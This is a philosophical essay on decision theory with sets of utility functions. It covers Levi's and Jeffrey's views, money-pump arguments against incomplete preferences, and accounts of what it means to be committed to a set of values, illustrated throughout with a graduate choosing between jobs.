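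Starting from preferences also has a drawback, which Nau acknowledges. If the father stakes a lot on the party's winning, he may think a win likely, or he may just care more about what he gets if it wins. Rescaling his utilities in one state affects his preferences exactly as changing that state's probability would. The usual method separates the two by assuming that utilities don't vary with the state, but his preferences can't confirm this assumption. Finding out what he believes about the election requires evidence besides his preferences, such as the polls he has read and what he concludes from them.

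### Jeffrey's "no" and Levi's "yes"

Suppose that a set of utility functions represents the utilities that a person or a couple assigns to basic outcomes, and a set of probability functions represents their beliefs. Each utility function, together with each probability function, determines utilities for more complex prospects. In *Levi's Decision Theory*, Leeds (1990) asks whether the person or couple is committed to all the utility assignments that we can construct this way. Leeds reports that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in effect answers no and that Levi answers yes, and sides with Jeffrey.

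Jeffrey's theory assigns a desirability to every proposition, including those the agent can't choose to make true. A proposition's desirability is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1984), Jeffrey points out that even a complete ranking of propositions normally fits infinitely many probability functions, each with its own utilities. If we think belief states are the same whenever they lead to the same ranking, we can identify the agent's belief state with the whole set of these functions. Jeffrey presents this as an intelligible view but doesn't insist on it, and he remarks that Levi's sets of probability functions seem to be the same thing.

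Levi (1985) argues that they are not. We can restate his main example with jobs. Suppose two probability–utility pairs both make law the best job, teaching second and music worst, with utilities of 1 for law and 0 for music. How would the agent rank the news that she will get either law or music against the news that she will get teaching?

| | Chances of law, teaching, music | Law or music | Teaching |
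|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pair B | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A's probabilities, B's utilities | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

On pair A, the desirability of "law or music" is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. Both original pairs rank teaching above "law or music", and they agree about every other proposition formed from the three jobs. But the crossed pair in the last row ranks "law or music" above teaching. So if we treat every probability function and every utility function in Jeffrey's pairs as permissible in Levi's sense, the agent has to permit a ranking that contradicts the original one.

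Levi considers two other ways to understand Jeffrey's sets. Each pair could be a hypothesis about the one probability function and the one utility function that the agent really has, which would make her probabilities imprecise rather than indeterminate. Or there might be no separate fact about what she believes, only a combined state of belief and desire that many pairs describe equally well. Levi compares this to the view that we can choose any geometry for space if we adjust the laws of physics to match. On this second reading, it makes no sense to combine the probability function from one pair with the utility function from another.

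*Indefinite Probability Judgment* (Jeffrey 1987) answers Levi's questions about how the two views are related but leaves aside which is better. On Leeds's question, both views can be right, each about a different kind of agent. If an agent has a complete ranking and the pairs are just different ways to describe it, she isn't committed to the crossed pairs, because they give her preferences she doesn't have. If she has no complete ranking because she has separate doubts about the facts and about what matters, it is reasonable to cross the pairs.

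Jeffrey also says that real people rank only some propositions, which makes the comparison less clear. Levi suspects that Jeffrey treats such a partial ranking as incomplete information about a complete one. But someone could agree with Jeffrey that her preferences determine the pairs and still hold that the preferences themselves are incomplete. She would then be in the position Nau describes, and whether she permits the crossed pairs would depend on her preferences.

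### How finely to divide the outcomes

According to Levi (1999) in *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value*, Leeds also objects that the options Levi's criterion permits can depend on how we divide up the possible consequences.

In the parents' bet, whether the graduate may choose teaching can depend on how finely she describes the results. Suppose she treats "having accepted the bet" as a single outcome. Both parents value it at 0.8, so she may decide that it has this utility on every permissible function, and she must then choose it over teaching. But if she divides it into "law after a win" and "music after a loss" and applies the cross-product rule, its expected utility ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and she may choose teaching.

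On Levi's account, she can't avoid this by always using the finest possible description, because we never find one. He holds that people consider whatever range of possibilities interests them and assume that they could consistently extend their evaluations if they considered more. The graduate can't extend hers consistently, because once she divides the outcome, she has to permit a utility of 0.2 for the bet, which she had ruled out.

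Levi can answer this objection for the bet, because he holds that outcomes should specify the information the agent cares about. If the graduate cares only about which job she gets, the bet is not an outcome in its own right, and she should not have given it a utility of 0.8 without asking what it would lead to. She should have taken the two jobs as the outcomes and permitted the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8 for the bet.

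It is less successful for the jobs themselves. She may care about law because it would probably pay well and about music because it would probably give her creative work, so her utilities for the jobs already depend on her beliefs about pay and about how orchestras are run. If those beliefs are indeterminate too, dividing each job into its possible results and crossing the two sets could widen the range of its utility, as it did for the bet. She could keep dividing until she reached outcomes that she values regardless of her other beliefs, but people seldom know exactly what those outcomes are. How much the cross-product rule permits her to do therefore depends partly on where she stops dividing.

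## Whether agents with sets of utilities can be led into sure losses

So far the graduate has mostly made one choice at a time. Critics of incomplete preferences suspect that she would do badly over a series of choices. A trader might offer her a series of swaps, each of which she is permitted to accept, that together leave her worse off on every utility function in her set. Decision theorists call such a series a money pump.

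### A swap and a swap back

Suppose she holds a contract for the law job. A trader offers to exchange it for a contract for the music job. If she accepts, the trader will offer to return the law contract in exchange for the music contract and a small fee. The fee lowers the utility of law by 0.01 on both functions.

| What she does | Result | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the first swap | Law | 1 | 0 |
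| Accepts the first and refuses the second | Music | 0 | 1 |
| Accepts both | Law, less the fee | 0.99 | −0.01 |

She prefers neither law to music nor music to law, and the fee is too small to change that. If she considers each swap in isolation, maximality and E-admissibility permit her to accept it. But if she accepts both, she has paid for a contract she could have kept for free.

Gustafsson (2022) uses series of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments* to argue that rational preferences must be complete. The simplest form of the argument is as follows.

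1. She knows in advance which swaps the trader will offer. (Otherwise her loss might show only that the trader knew more than she did.)
2. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what she can still get, and not on what she has passed up.
3. So the second swap is not irrational, because she doesn't prefer music to law less the fee.
4. The first swap is not irrational either, because she doesn't prefer law to music.
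5. But it is irrational to pay for something she could have kept for free.
6. If her preferences and beliefs are rational, an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice.
7. So her preferences are not rational.

*Money-Pump Arguments* calls the second premise decision-tree separability, and much of the dispute is about whether to accept it.

### Being permitted to lose and being required to

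Gustafsson does not base the case on this series, because nothing in the graduate's preferences requires her to pay. She could stop after the first swap, and the trader would only have exchanged one contract for another. But if someone has cyclic preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can arrange the offers so that her preferences require her to pay even though she foresees everything.

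Gustafsson also rejects the fourth premise. If the graduate accepted both swaps, at least one of those choices would be irrational. Given separability, it can't be the second, so it must be the first. But whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she will do later. Accepting the first swap is therefore irrational even if she would later keep the music contract. A rational person with her preferences would refuse the first swap as a precaution.

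This precaution protects her from the simple series but exposes her to a longer one. She again starts with the law contract. The trader makes up to four offers and stops as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Law, less one fee | Second offer |
| Second | Law, less two fees | Third offer |
| Third | Music | Fourth offer |
| Fourth | Music, less one fee | Law, with no fee |

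She can work out what to do by starting from the end.

1. At the fourth offer she might do either, since she prefers neither result.
2. So refusing the third offer might leave her with music less a fee, which is worse than music, and it can't get her anything she prefers to music. As a precaution, she would accept.
3. The second offer is therefore a choice between law less two fees and music. She prefers neither, so she might do either.
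4. So refusing the first offer might leave her with law less two fees, and it can't get her anything she prefers to law less one fee. As a precaution, she must accept and pay.

She ends up paying a fee, although she could have kept law for free by refusing all four offers. If rationality requires the precaution, then it now requires her, given her preferences, to lose.

The precaution looks much less reasonable once we consider her utility functions. In the simple series, suppose she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she would keep music after the first swap. On her second function, that swap has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.01) = 0.899, while refusing it has a utility of 0. E-admissibility permits the swap whenever she puts this chance above about 1 per cent. The swap can't lead to anything she prefers to law, because she would prefer music only if both functions ranked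 it higher, but her second function ranks it much higher. Similarly, in the longer series, refusing the third offer may get her law, which her first function ranks far above music.

Gustafsson replies that the argument for the precaution doesn't depend on what she expects to do, so it holds even if she is certain she would keep music. But this makes the conclusion harder to accept. It implies that a swap she could otherwise reasonably make becomes irrational because the trader will later make an offer she is sure to refuse.

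Rabinowicz has argued against the sixth premise using a similar case, in which the agent is undecided between two rankings. Each swap is best on one of the rankings, so neither is irrational, but the series is irrational because both rankings put its result below what she started with. Gustafsson answers that a ban on the series would then be useless, since it would never require her to do anything differently. This is a fair challenge, because she can rule out the losing series when she makes her plans, but that won't help unless the plan still gives her some reason to follow it when the second offer arrives.

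### Looking back at what she turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who has proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down, suggests a policy that gives the past this role. Under it, the agent never chooses an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. The graduate turned down law when she swapped it for music, so she may not now take law less a fee, and she keeps music.

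The policy also protects her in the longer series. If she reaches the fourth offer, she has turned down music, so she must choose law rather than music less a fee. By the second offer, she has turned down law less one fee, so she may not accept law less two fees. Refusing the first offer will therefore get her either law or music. Neither is worse than law less one fee, and law is better, so Gustafsson's own precaution now requires her to refuse the first offer.

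If she foresees all the offers and her preferences are transitive, the policy never makes her choose against a preference. Suppose it forbids Y because she turned down X, which she prefers to Y, and this leaves only Z. If she preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity she would also prefer X to Z. Y and Z would both be worse than X, so with foresight she would not have turned X down.

The drawback is that what she may do now depends on her history. Suppose a second graduate has the same values but has held only a music contract. When the trader offers law less a fee, the second graduate may accept, but the first may not. Gustafsson thinks this gives weight to a sunk cost. Once the first graduate has given up the law contract, the fact that she could have kept it is no reason to prefer music to law less a fee.

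She might answer that she dislikes having paid for something she could have kept. Then law less a fee is a worse outcome for her if she previously gave up law than if she didn't, and her current preferences explain why she refuses the second swap. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about this history for its own sake. She would also refuse the second swap if she instead dropped her first function when she chose music, but Gustafsson would say she was then conceding that her original preferences were defective.

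A more modest proposal is that she should carry out a plan unless she prefers not to. Gustafsson accepts that this would block the argument if rationality required it, and that she would never have to choose against a preference. But he objects that if she has no preference for following the plan, it is hard to see why abandoning it would be irrational.

The comparison with sunk costs is not quite right, though, because people who honour sunk costs typically pass up something they now prefer, such as a quiet evening at home instead of a play they no longer want to see. The graduate gives up nothing that she prefers to music. Her values don't settle the second choice, so she has to settle it some other way, and a policy that protects her from sure losses seems better than a coin toss. This shows that it is reasonable for her to take her first choice into account, but not that it would be irrational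 to ignore it.

The policy works less well when offers come as a surprise. Suppose she swaps law for music, the orchestra unexpectedly closes, and the only jobs left are law less a fee and something even worse. The policy forbids both, because both are worse than law, which she turned down. It needs an exception for cases where every option still available is worse than what she gave up.

### Commitments that come with a choice

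Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* discusses a related puzzle from Hedden, restated here with jobs. On Monday the graduate decides whether to attach the signing bonus to the law contract or to the music contract. On Tuesday she chooses a contract. If she attaches the bonus to law and then takes music, she gets music without the bonus, although she could have had music with it. But on Tuesday she has no preference between law with the bonus and music without it.

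Bradley concludes that an agent's preferences make an option permissible if it is at least as good as every alternative, but not merely because she prefers no alternative to it. When no option is at least as good as all the others, her preferences don't determine which options are permissible, and she needs some way of picking. Bradley argues that some ways of picking are more rational than others, and that a good one keeps later picks consistent with earlier ones. By attaching the bonus to law on Monday, the agent commits herself to taking law on Tuesday, whether or not she thinks about Tuesday at the time. Bradley compares this to asserting a claim, which commits a person to its logical consequences even if they haven't worked them out.

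Unlike a plan, such a commitment doesn't require her to have foreseen the later choice. Bradley says the view is consistent with separability, as long as separability applies only to choices her preferences settle, and not to picking. But Bradley leaves open how serious a fault it is to pick the other way. If it is irrational, separability is false for some of her decisions. If picking consistently is only a recommendation, she is still permitted to end up with the worse result. So anyone who thinks rationality forbids the loss has to accept that picking the other way is irrational, and that separability is false for some of her decisions.

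### Considering anticipated choices together

Levi discusses a similar worry, raised by Walley, about agents who use security to break ties. Suppose an agent permits every probability from 0 to 1 for some event and values money at a constant rate. Someone offers her two bets on the event, one after the other.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| First bet only | $55 | −$45 |
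| Second bet only | −$45 | $55 |
| Both bets | $10 | $10 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

If she considers each bet on its own, she refuses it, because its lowest expected payment is −$45 and refusing guarantees $0. She ends up with nothing, although accepting both would have given her $10 for certain.

Levi answers that if she expects both offers, she should consider them together. Refusing both bets is then not E-admissible, because accepting both is better on every permissible probability, and she should accept both on grounds of security. If she doesn't expect the second offer, refusing the first is no mistake. If she is unsure whether the second offer will come, she can include that uncertainty in the calculation. For example, if she would accept the second bet when offered it, and the chance of that offer is r, the lowest expected payment from accepting the first bet is 55r − 45 dollars,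 which is positive when r is above 9/11, or about 82 per cent.

This is a good answer to Walley, and the agent doesn't have to look back. Once she has accepted the first bet, security also requires her to accept the second, because that raises her lowest payment from −$45 to $10.

Levi's advice is only part of an answer to the trader. If the graduate considers the two swaps together, she will reject the plan of accepting both, because keeping law is better on each of her functions. But when the second offer arrives she can no longer keep law, and the two remaining options are both E-admissible. Her choice of music hasn't changed this, since Levi holds that choosing an E-admissible option does not commit her to treating a function on which it is best as the only permissible one. Her first function is still permissible, and paying the fee is better on that function. So the advice prevents the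 loss only if she also has some reason to carry out the plan she chose.

### Giving each function a veto

She could instead keep what she has unless both functions rank the alternative higher. Wentworth and Lorell examine this rule in *Why Not Subagents?*. It protects the graduate from the trader because her first function does not rank music above law, so she refuses to swap law for music.

But it can make her miss a sure gain. Suppose the second offer is law with a bonus instead of law less a fee. Both functions rank law with the bonus above what she started with, but she never reaches the second offer because her first function still rules out the first swap.

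Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two people who share a pizza and have to agree on any change of topping.

| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They would do better with a contract in which each gives up one veto.

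The contract may need a random element to be fair to both. Suppose 30 of their pizzas start with mushroom and could change to anchovy, 90 start with anchovy and could change to pepperoni, and each pizza gets only one such offer. With both vetoes in place, David's total utility is 300 and John's is 150. If they drop both vetoes, John's total rises to 300 but David's falls to 270. If John drops his veto and David drops his with probability one third, they can expect the same number of anchovy pizzas as with both vetoes in place, and 30 pepperoni pizzas instead of the 30 with mushroom. David's expected total is then 330 and John's is 180.

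Wentworth and Lorell argue that such an improvement is possible whenever B is better than A and some third option is incomparable with both. If no such trio exists, the options fall into levels that a single utility function can represent. They conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them, or in their words, "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization".

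This is a strong argument against the veto rule, but that rule is only one way to act on incomplete preferences. If the graduate knows that law with a bonus will follow, she can compare whole plans and accept both swaps without completing her preferences. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the people in their example are oddly short-sighted, since they ignore the future when trading but consider it when signing the contract. They suggest this combination might fit a system whose preferences a designer, or evolution, has shaped in advance.

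An agent often doesn't know what she will be offered later, but this doesn't restore the argument. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the trader will offer law with a bonus worth 0.01 after the first swap. Swapping and then accepting that offer if it comes has an expected utility of 0.505 on each function. Law has utilities of 1 and 0, so this plan is incomparable with keeping law. If she keeps law, she may miss the bonus, but her choice isn't worse than the swapping plan on both functions.

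### Acting as if she had one utility function

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen formally defends agents like the graduate. The paper distinguishes agents whose preferences never force them to accept a sure loss from agents who also never accept a sure loss, or pass up a sure gain, when they could have done otherwise. An agent who follows Petersen's rule meets both conditions. At each point, the agent takes the plans that are acceptable among those still available and rules out any that is worse than a plan available earlier.

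The rule for which options are acceptable comes from Richard Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, which argues that rationality does not require complete preferences. An agent following it eliminates every option that is worse than another, and then any option she finds equal to one she has eliminated. For the graduate, this is the same as maximality, because her preferences are transitive.

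Petersen proves that the rule prevents these losses under several accounts of how agents plan ahead, including some cases where the agent is uncertain about what will happen. But the rule depends on plans that are no longer available, so Gustafsson would object to it on the same grounds as before. The theorems show that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses, but not that rationality requires the agent to follow the rule.

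The graduate can avoid a sure loss by picking either of her functions at the start of a series of choices and maximising its expected utility throughout. No other plan can then be better on both functions, because it would have to be better on the one she is using. During that series, she acts exactly like someone with a single utility function. But she need not use the same function in the next series, and on Levi's account the other function remains permissible throughout.

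In the discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that such an agent in effect completes its preferences at the outset, by settling on a plan and then acting as though it had complete preferences favouring that plan. Petersen replies that this confuses what the agent does with what it was required to do. The graduate might choose music today from a menu of law, law with a bonus, and music, and choose law with the bonus when offered the same menu again. She might also choose law when the only alternative is music. As in the small-improvement argument, no single utility function fits all three choices.

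Her preferences might also seem to become complete more gradually. If she refuses to accept anything worse than an option she has turned down, each refusal can restrict her later choices. Suppose she turns down law with a bonus to take music, and someone then unexpectedly offers her law without the bonus. Her policy requires her to keep music, although she doesn't prefer either job to the other. After enough surprises like this, her past refusals could settle many choices that her values leave open.

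Petersen shows that this process has limits. If an agent's options divide into groups, so that she can compare any two options in the same group but none in different groups, at least one option from each group always remains open to her. This result doesn't cover most sets of utility functions. The graduate can't compare law with music, but she can compare each with a year in prison, so her options don't divide up in this way. A weaker result does apply to her. If the available options are incomparable with each other and no option she could ever face is better than any of them, she may still choose any of them.

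Her past refusals can determine what she chooses without giving her a preference. She keeps music because she turned down a better version of law, not because she ranks music above law. If the first offer had been law without the bonus, she could have taken it. Someone who preferred music would pay at least a small amount to avoid ending up with law, but the graduate had no need to pay anything before she made any of these choices.

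## Being committed to a set without representing it

The graduate's jobs have had exact utilities throughout, which few real graduates could supply. In the 2006 article, Levi gives the two leaders who disagree about a war the same real-valued utility function for the outcomes, and he admits in a footnote that this assumption is "extremely unrealistic". But he adds that it is "quite realistic" to say that the leaders are committed to a set of permissible utility functions, even if they don't consciously represent their values in this way.

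Levi changes standard decision theory in two ways. First, he replaces the single utility function with a set of functions, which is more complicated but requires fewer convictions. Someone with a single function needs an exact rate of exchange between every pair of goods, while someone with only a few firm convictions has a large set. Second, he describes people as committed to certain utilities rather than as having them, so his claim can be true of someone whose actual judgments are muddled. A defender of standard decision theory could accept the second change without the first, and say that people are committed to a single utility function but often fail to live up to it.

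### Commitment and performance

Levi worked out the idea of commitment mainly for beliefs. In *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (1999), he distinguishes three things we can mean by saying that someone believes Bill is Joe's father.

- Her convictions commit her to having the dispositions that go with this belief.
- She has some of these dispositions. For example, she would say yes if someone asked her, and she would include Joe in a party for Bill's children.
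- She has acted on some of them, perhaps by telling someone that Bill is Joe's father.

Suppose she then learns that Joe is married to Sue. She is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, but she may not work this out until later. When she does, her commitments stay the same, but her performance improves, since she now has dispositions that she was already committed to having. People fall short of their commitments because they forget things, can't do the necessary calculations or are upset, and Levi thinks that nobody fulfils all of them.

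Levi says that the same approach works for value judgments. Suppose the graduate accepts the following.

1. She may evaluate the jobs in two ways. On the first, law is best, music is worst, and teaching is two fifths of the way up from music to law. On the second, music is best, law is worst, and teaching is two fifths of the way up from law to music.
2. An uncertain option is worth the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
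3. She should prefer one option to another if it is better on both evaluations.

She has never considered a coin toss between law and music. But the toss is worth 0.5 on each evaluation and teaching is worth only 0.4, so she is already committed to preferring the toss to teaching.

Her two rankings of the jobs alone wouldn't commit her to this, because the same rankings favour teaching in the second version, where it is three fifths of the way up. But she only has to think that teaching is closer to the worst job than to the best on both evaluations, and she can think that without exact figures. A rough judgment can therefore produce a definite commitment, which makes Levi's claim more believable than it would be if she had to have the numbers in mind.

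Suppose a friend describes the coin toss to her, and she says she would rather teach. When the friend points out what her evaluations imply, she might respond in several ways.

| Her response | Her commitments | Her performance |
|---|---|---|
| She agrees and now prefers the toss | Unchanged | Improves |
| She decides that teaching is better than she had thought, and puts it three fifths of the way up on both evaluations | Change | Her preference for teaching now fits them |
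| She revises nothing but still insists on teaching | Unchanged | Still falls short |

For Levi, an agent needs a good reason to change her commitments, but no further reason to fulfil the ones she has. Hinzen, in *The mind we do not change*, describes this as a distinction between inquiry and therapy. Inquiry is how she would justify a change of mind, while therapy is whatever helps her do what she is already committed to doing, such as training or perhaps a calculator.

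The second response may not change her commitments. When she says that teaching is better than she had thought, she may be changing her values, or she may have first described them carelessly. If she was careless, she was committed to preferring teaching all along, and her first answer to her friend was right. To tell which happened, we need to know what she was committed to before the conversation began.

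### Promises and vows

Olsson suggests thinking of a commitment to believe something as a promise to believe it, although there are important differences. Breaking a promise doesn't cancel it. In the same way, the graduate can be committed to preferring the toss while she is refusing it.

Levi (1997), in *Rationality and commitment*, compares attitudes such as beliefs and value judgments to religious vows, which often create obligations that "only an angel could fulfil". Vows are a better comparison for commitments the graduate hasn't thought about, because someone who takes a vow rarely knows everything it will require. Her commitments cover infinitely many lotteries, and nobody could form a separate preference about each. Levi requires only that she fulfil a commitment when the occasion calls for it and, if she can't, that she look for ways to become able to.

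A promise normally has a recipient, who can release the promiser and can complain if the promiser breaks it. But nobody has a complaint against the graduate if she fails to prefer the toss, and she doesn't need anyone's permission to revise her evaluations. This difference matters less on Liberman's theory, on which a promise to do something expresses a resolution to do it, and the resolution already commits you, other things being equal. So there can be a commitment without a recipient. However, people usually know what they have resolved to do, and the graduate has resolved nothing about coin tosses. At most, she has resolved to evaluate the jobs in certain ways, and we still need to explain how this commits her to the consequences.

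Levi also describes these commitments as obligations, which seems too strong. A gangster who values loyalty above innocent lives may be committed to preferring a murder to a betrayal, but he surely has no obligation to prefer it. Kazemi argues in *Propositional Attitudes as Commitments* that we should keep commitments and obligations apart, though they are closely connected. The gangster is then committed to this preference only as long as he holds his values, and he could and should give them up.

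### Whether she would correct herself

Savage asked readers to judge his principles of rational choice partly by how they would react to noticing that they had violated them. Helzner develops this into a test, on which an agent is committed to a standard if she judges that she would seek appropriate therapy on noticing that she had violated it. She can therefore be committed to a standard she is currently violating.

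To apply this to the graduate, we could ask her to imagine that she has chosen teaching over the toss and then seen the calculation. If she says she would regard her choice as a mistake and want to reverse it, this is evidence that she was committed to preferring the toss.

The test can also distinguish sets that produce the same preferences between every pair of lotteries. Imagining a case where she tosses a coin when she could have had law or music for certain, a graduate should regard the toss as a mistake if she permits only the two original functions, but she need not if she also permits their averages.

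But the graduate may be wrong about how she would react. She might sincerely expect to correct herself but, when the time came, keep the teaching job anyway. We could look at her actual reaction instead, but that may depend on how we present the case. If we show her the calculation first, she may decide that her reluctance to toss the coin was a mistake. If we first remind her that she prefers neither law nor music to teaching, she may decide that the mistake is in the rule behind the calculation.

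Testing her for a commitment could also give her one. A trusting student might accept any correction from a teacher, including one based on a rule she had never accepted. To have been committed already, she has to change her answer because she sees that it conflicts with something she already accepts, and a record of her answers won't show whether that was her reason.

### Dispositions to choose

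Helzner's test gives us evidence of what an agent is committed to, but we can also ask what makes her committed to it. Perhaps it is just how she is disposed to choose. On this account, she is committed to a set of utility functions if she would choose only options that are best according to some function in the set.

One difficulty is that her dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose she would turn down the toss whenever she was offered a choice between it and teaching. This account implies that she is not committed to preferring the toss, even if turning it down is a mistake. It therefore removes the gap between what she is committed to and what she does.

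An agent's choices need not express a judgment about which option is better. In *Marginal Utility Matters*, Mandler (2025) argues that people with incomplete preferences often keep what they have or take the safest option, without regarding it as better than the alternatives. The "revealed preferences" inferred from these choices can violate the standard axioms, even if the agent's way of choosing never leads to an outcome worse than another she could have had.

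The graduate's jobs show how this can happen. Suppose she keeps her current contract unless both functions favour a change, and she receives each of the offers below separately.

| Contract she holds | Contract on offer | What she does | Apparent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Music | Keeps law | Law over music |
| Music | Law with a small bonus | Keeps music | Music over law with the bonus |
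| Law | Law with the bonus | Accepts | Law with the bonus over law |

The apparent preferences form a cycle. But if a preference is her own judgment of what is better, only the last row shows a preference. The first two rows show a habit of keeping what she has when her utility functions disagree.

Behavioural economists often explain such habits by supposing that a person's preferences change with what she owns. Mandler (2004) points out in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* that unchanging but incomplete preferences can explain the same behaviour. *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, extends this kind of explanation to other apparent anomalies, including the sunk cost effect. The two explanations differ on whether the graduate changes her mind about law and music each time she signs a contract. Someone who identifies her values with her choices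 would say that she does, but she may have held the same two evaluations throughout.

Dispositions to choose can't even distinguish commitment to two functions from commitment to one. Suppose one graduate has only the first function, while another permits both but always follows the first because her family expects it. They would make the same choice from every menu. But if the second took the music job one day, she, unlike the first, would see nothing to correct, except perhaps how she had treated her family. We could distinguish the two graduates by also considering their dispositions to criticise and correct their own choices, but then the account would no longer rest on dispositions to choose alone.

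### The best interpretation of her behaviour

Some philosophers hold that a person has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of her behaviour as a whole. Williams discusses Robert Stalnaker's version of this view in *Commitment issues in the naive theory of belief*. In his version, an interpretation assigns beliefs and desires to a person's internal states. It is correct only if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

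This approach easily explains how someone could have a set of utility functions without representing it, because nobody has to find the functions in her brain. It can also allow for mistakes, since the best interpretation of her may not make sense of everything she does.

Several utility functions can explain a graduate's behaviour equally well without her having the set of them all. A set of equally good interpretations is different from a single interpretation that attributes a set, much as Jeffrey's sets differ from Levi's. Suppose she has applied for law jobs half the time and music jobs the other half, when she could have applied for either. If we attribute to her only the function that favours law, or only the one that favours music, half of her applications were mistakes. If we attribute the set of both, with each function permissible, none of them were.

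So when we interpret an agent's choices, we should be able to attribute a whole set of utility functions to her. The problem is that if we have watched her make a hundred choices, adding utility functions to the set never reduces the number of those choices it explains.

| Functions we attribute to her | Choices that are best on at least one |
|---|---|
| The average of the two | 80 |
| The two original functions | 94 |
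| Every utility function | 100 |

The last set can't be the best interpretation, because it would permit anything, so we would learn nothing about her from it. We have to balance how much a set explains against how much it rules out, but her choices don't determine the right balance. We could do better by also considering what she says about her choices, as any sensible interpreter would. She might explain that she avoids the averages because she thinks a life of half-measures would be a failure. That would favour the two original functions over a set that includes their averages. But nothing she is likely to say or do would favour 0.4 over 0.41 for teaching, so this account would select a range of similar sets. That may be accurate, since real commitments are often vague.

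Levi is dissatisfied with the account for a different reason. Interpreters attribute beliefs and desires because these explain and predict behaviour, and Levi thinks that models of rational belief and desire do this badly. If the graduate often contradicts herself, the best explanation may be that her values are muddled. Levi might instead attribute coherent values to her and describe the contradictions as failures of performance, but we have no good reason to prefer his description unless she treats them as mistakes.

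### What follows from what she accepts

Robert Brandom distinguishes acknowledged commitments from consequential ones. Skovgaard-Olsen (2015) explains in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, the Preface Paradox, and Doxastic Commitments* that acknowledged commitments are those a person is disposed to avow, and consequential commitments are those that follow from them. Someone who says that Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia is also committed to the claim that Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh, whether or not she has thought about it.

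Brandom pictures a conversation as a game in which each person keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to. Committing oneself to a claim means taking responsibility for defending it if someone challenges it. The graduate acknowledges her two evaluations and the expected utility rule, and a listener who understands them can add the preference for the toss to her score before she has thought of it. Brandom (2011), in *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?*, similarly treats actions as performances for which people can request and give reasons.

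Skovgaard-Olsen holds that people show they recognise a norm by accepting challenges based on it, even if they can't follow it unaided. When Bertrand Russell wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege that Frege's axioms for set theory were inconsistent, Frege saw the problem immediately. He wasn't irrational to have believed the axioms, but he would have been if he had ignored the letter. Similarly, the graduate isn't irrational just because she has never considered the coin toss, but she owes her friend some answer once the friend has explained the calculation.

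This account explains how an agent's commitment can extend beyond anything she has thought about, which is hard to explain on the other two accounts. It also does better at determining which set she is committed to if we combine it with Levi's definition, on which a function is permissible unless the agent has ruled it out. Her set is then the largest one compatible with everything she has ruled out.

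Suppose she has only two convictions, that a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of law and a 40 per cent chance of music is at least as good as teaching, and so is the lottery with the chances reversed. If law has utility l, music m and teaching t, a permissible function must satisfy

0.6l + 0.4m ≥ t and 0.4l + 0.6m ≥ t.

These are exactly her two original functions and all their averages, setting aside changes of scale and the constant functions. She rules out the constant functions if she cares which job she gets. So her two convictions commit her to the larger set. To be committed to the two original functions alone, she must also have ruled out the averages. That would be a further conviction, which she could reveal by rejecting a compromise.

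Even this method won't always give one exact set. If she says only that teaching is "a fairly poor compromise", people keeping score could reasonably disagree about which functions this rules out. They may also disagree about what follows from her remark, since a listener who rejects independence wouldn't add the preference for the toss to her score.

Williams distinguishes two views of such disagreements. On an internalist view, a person's commitments depend on the rules of inference she accepts, while on an externalist view they depend on which rules are correct. The graduate accepts the expected utility rule, which leads to the toss, so the internalist view is enough to say that she is committed to it. If she rejected the rule, we could say this only by taking the externalist view and first establishing that the rule is correct. Since the rule is in dispute, it is safer to attribute commitments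 to people based on the rules they accept.

In *How Normative Is Brandom's Inferentialism?*, Laurier doubts that commitment in Brandom's sense is normative. If Laurier is right, "she is committed to preferring the toss" might mean only that the preference follows from what she accepts. That could still be true of someone who had never considered the toss, but we would need a further argument to show that she should change her answer.

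### Convictions that conflict

Hidden inconsistencies cause a more serious problem. Williams imagines someone who believes the axioms of arithmetic but, because of bad testimony, believes that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. The axioms imply the theorem, so her beliefs are inconsistent, and in classical logic everything follows from an inconsistency. She therefore seems committed to believing every absurdity.

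The same thing can happen with utility functions. Suppose the graduate has the two convictions above and also believes, without noticing the conflict, that teaching is better than an even coin toss between law and music. The first two imply 0.5l + 0.5m ≥ t, and the third implies 0.5l + 0.5m < t. No utility function satisfies all three, so her set is empty. The unanimity rule then breaks down, because every member of an empty set trivially ranks each option at least as high as every other. The rule therefore makes her indifferent between all her options.

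Most people probably have some conflicting convictions like these. If one conflict emptied the set, Levi's "quite realistic" claim would be false of most of us, so we need some way to limit a conflict's effect on the set.

Skovgaard-Olsen's account of Brandom suggests one. When a speaker makes incompatible claims, listeners stop treating her as entitled to the claims that conflict, rather than attributing every possible claim to her. Someone keeping score for the graduate could therefore set aside her three convictions about teaching until she sorts them out, while still holding her to her preference for a law job with a bonus over the same job without one.

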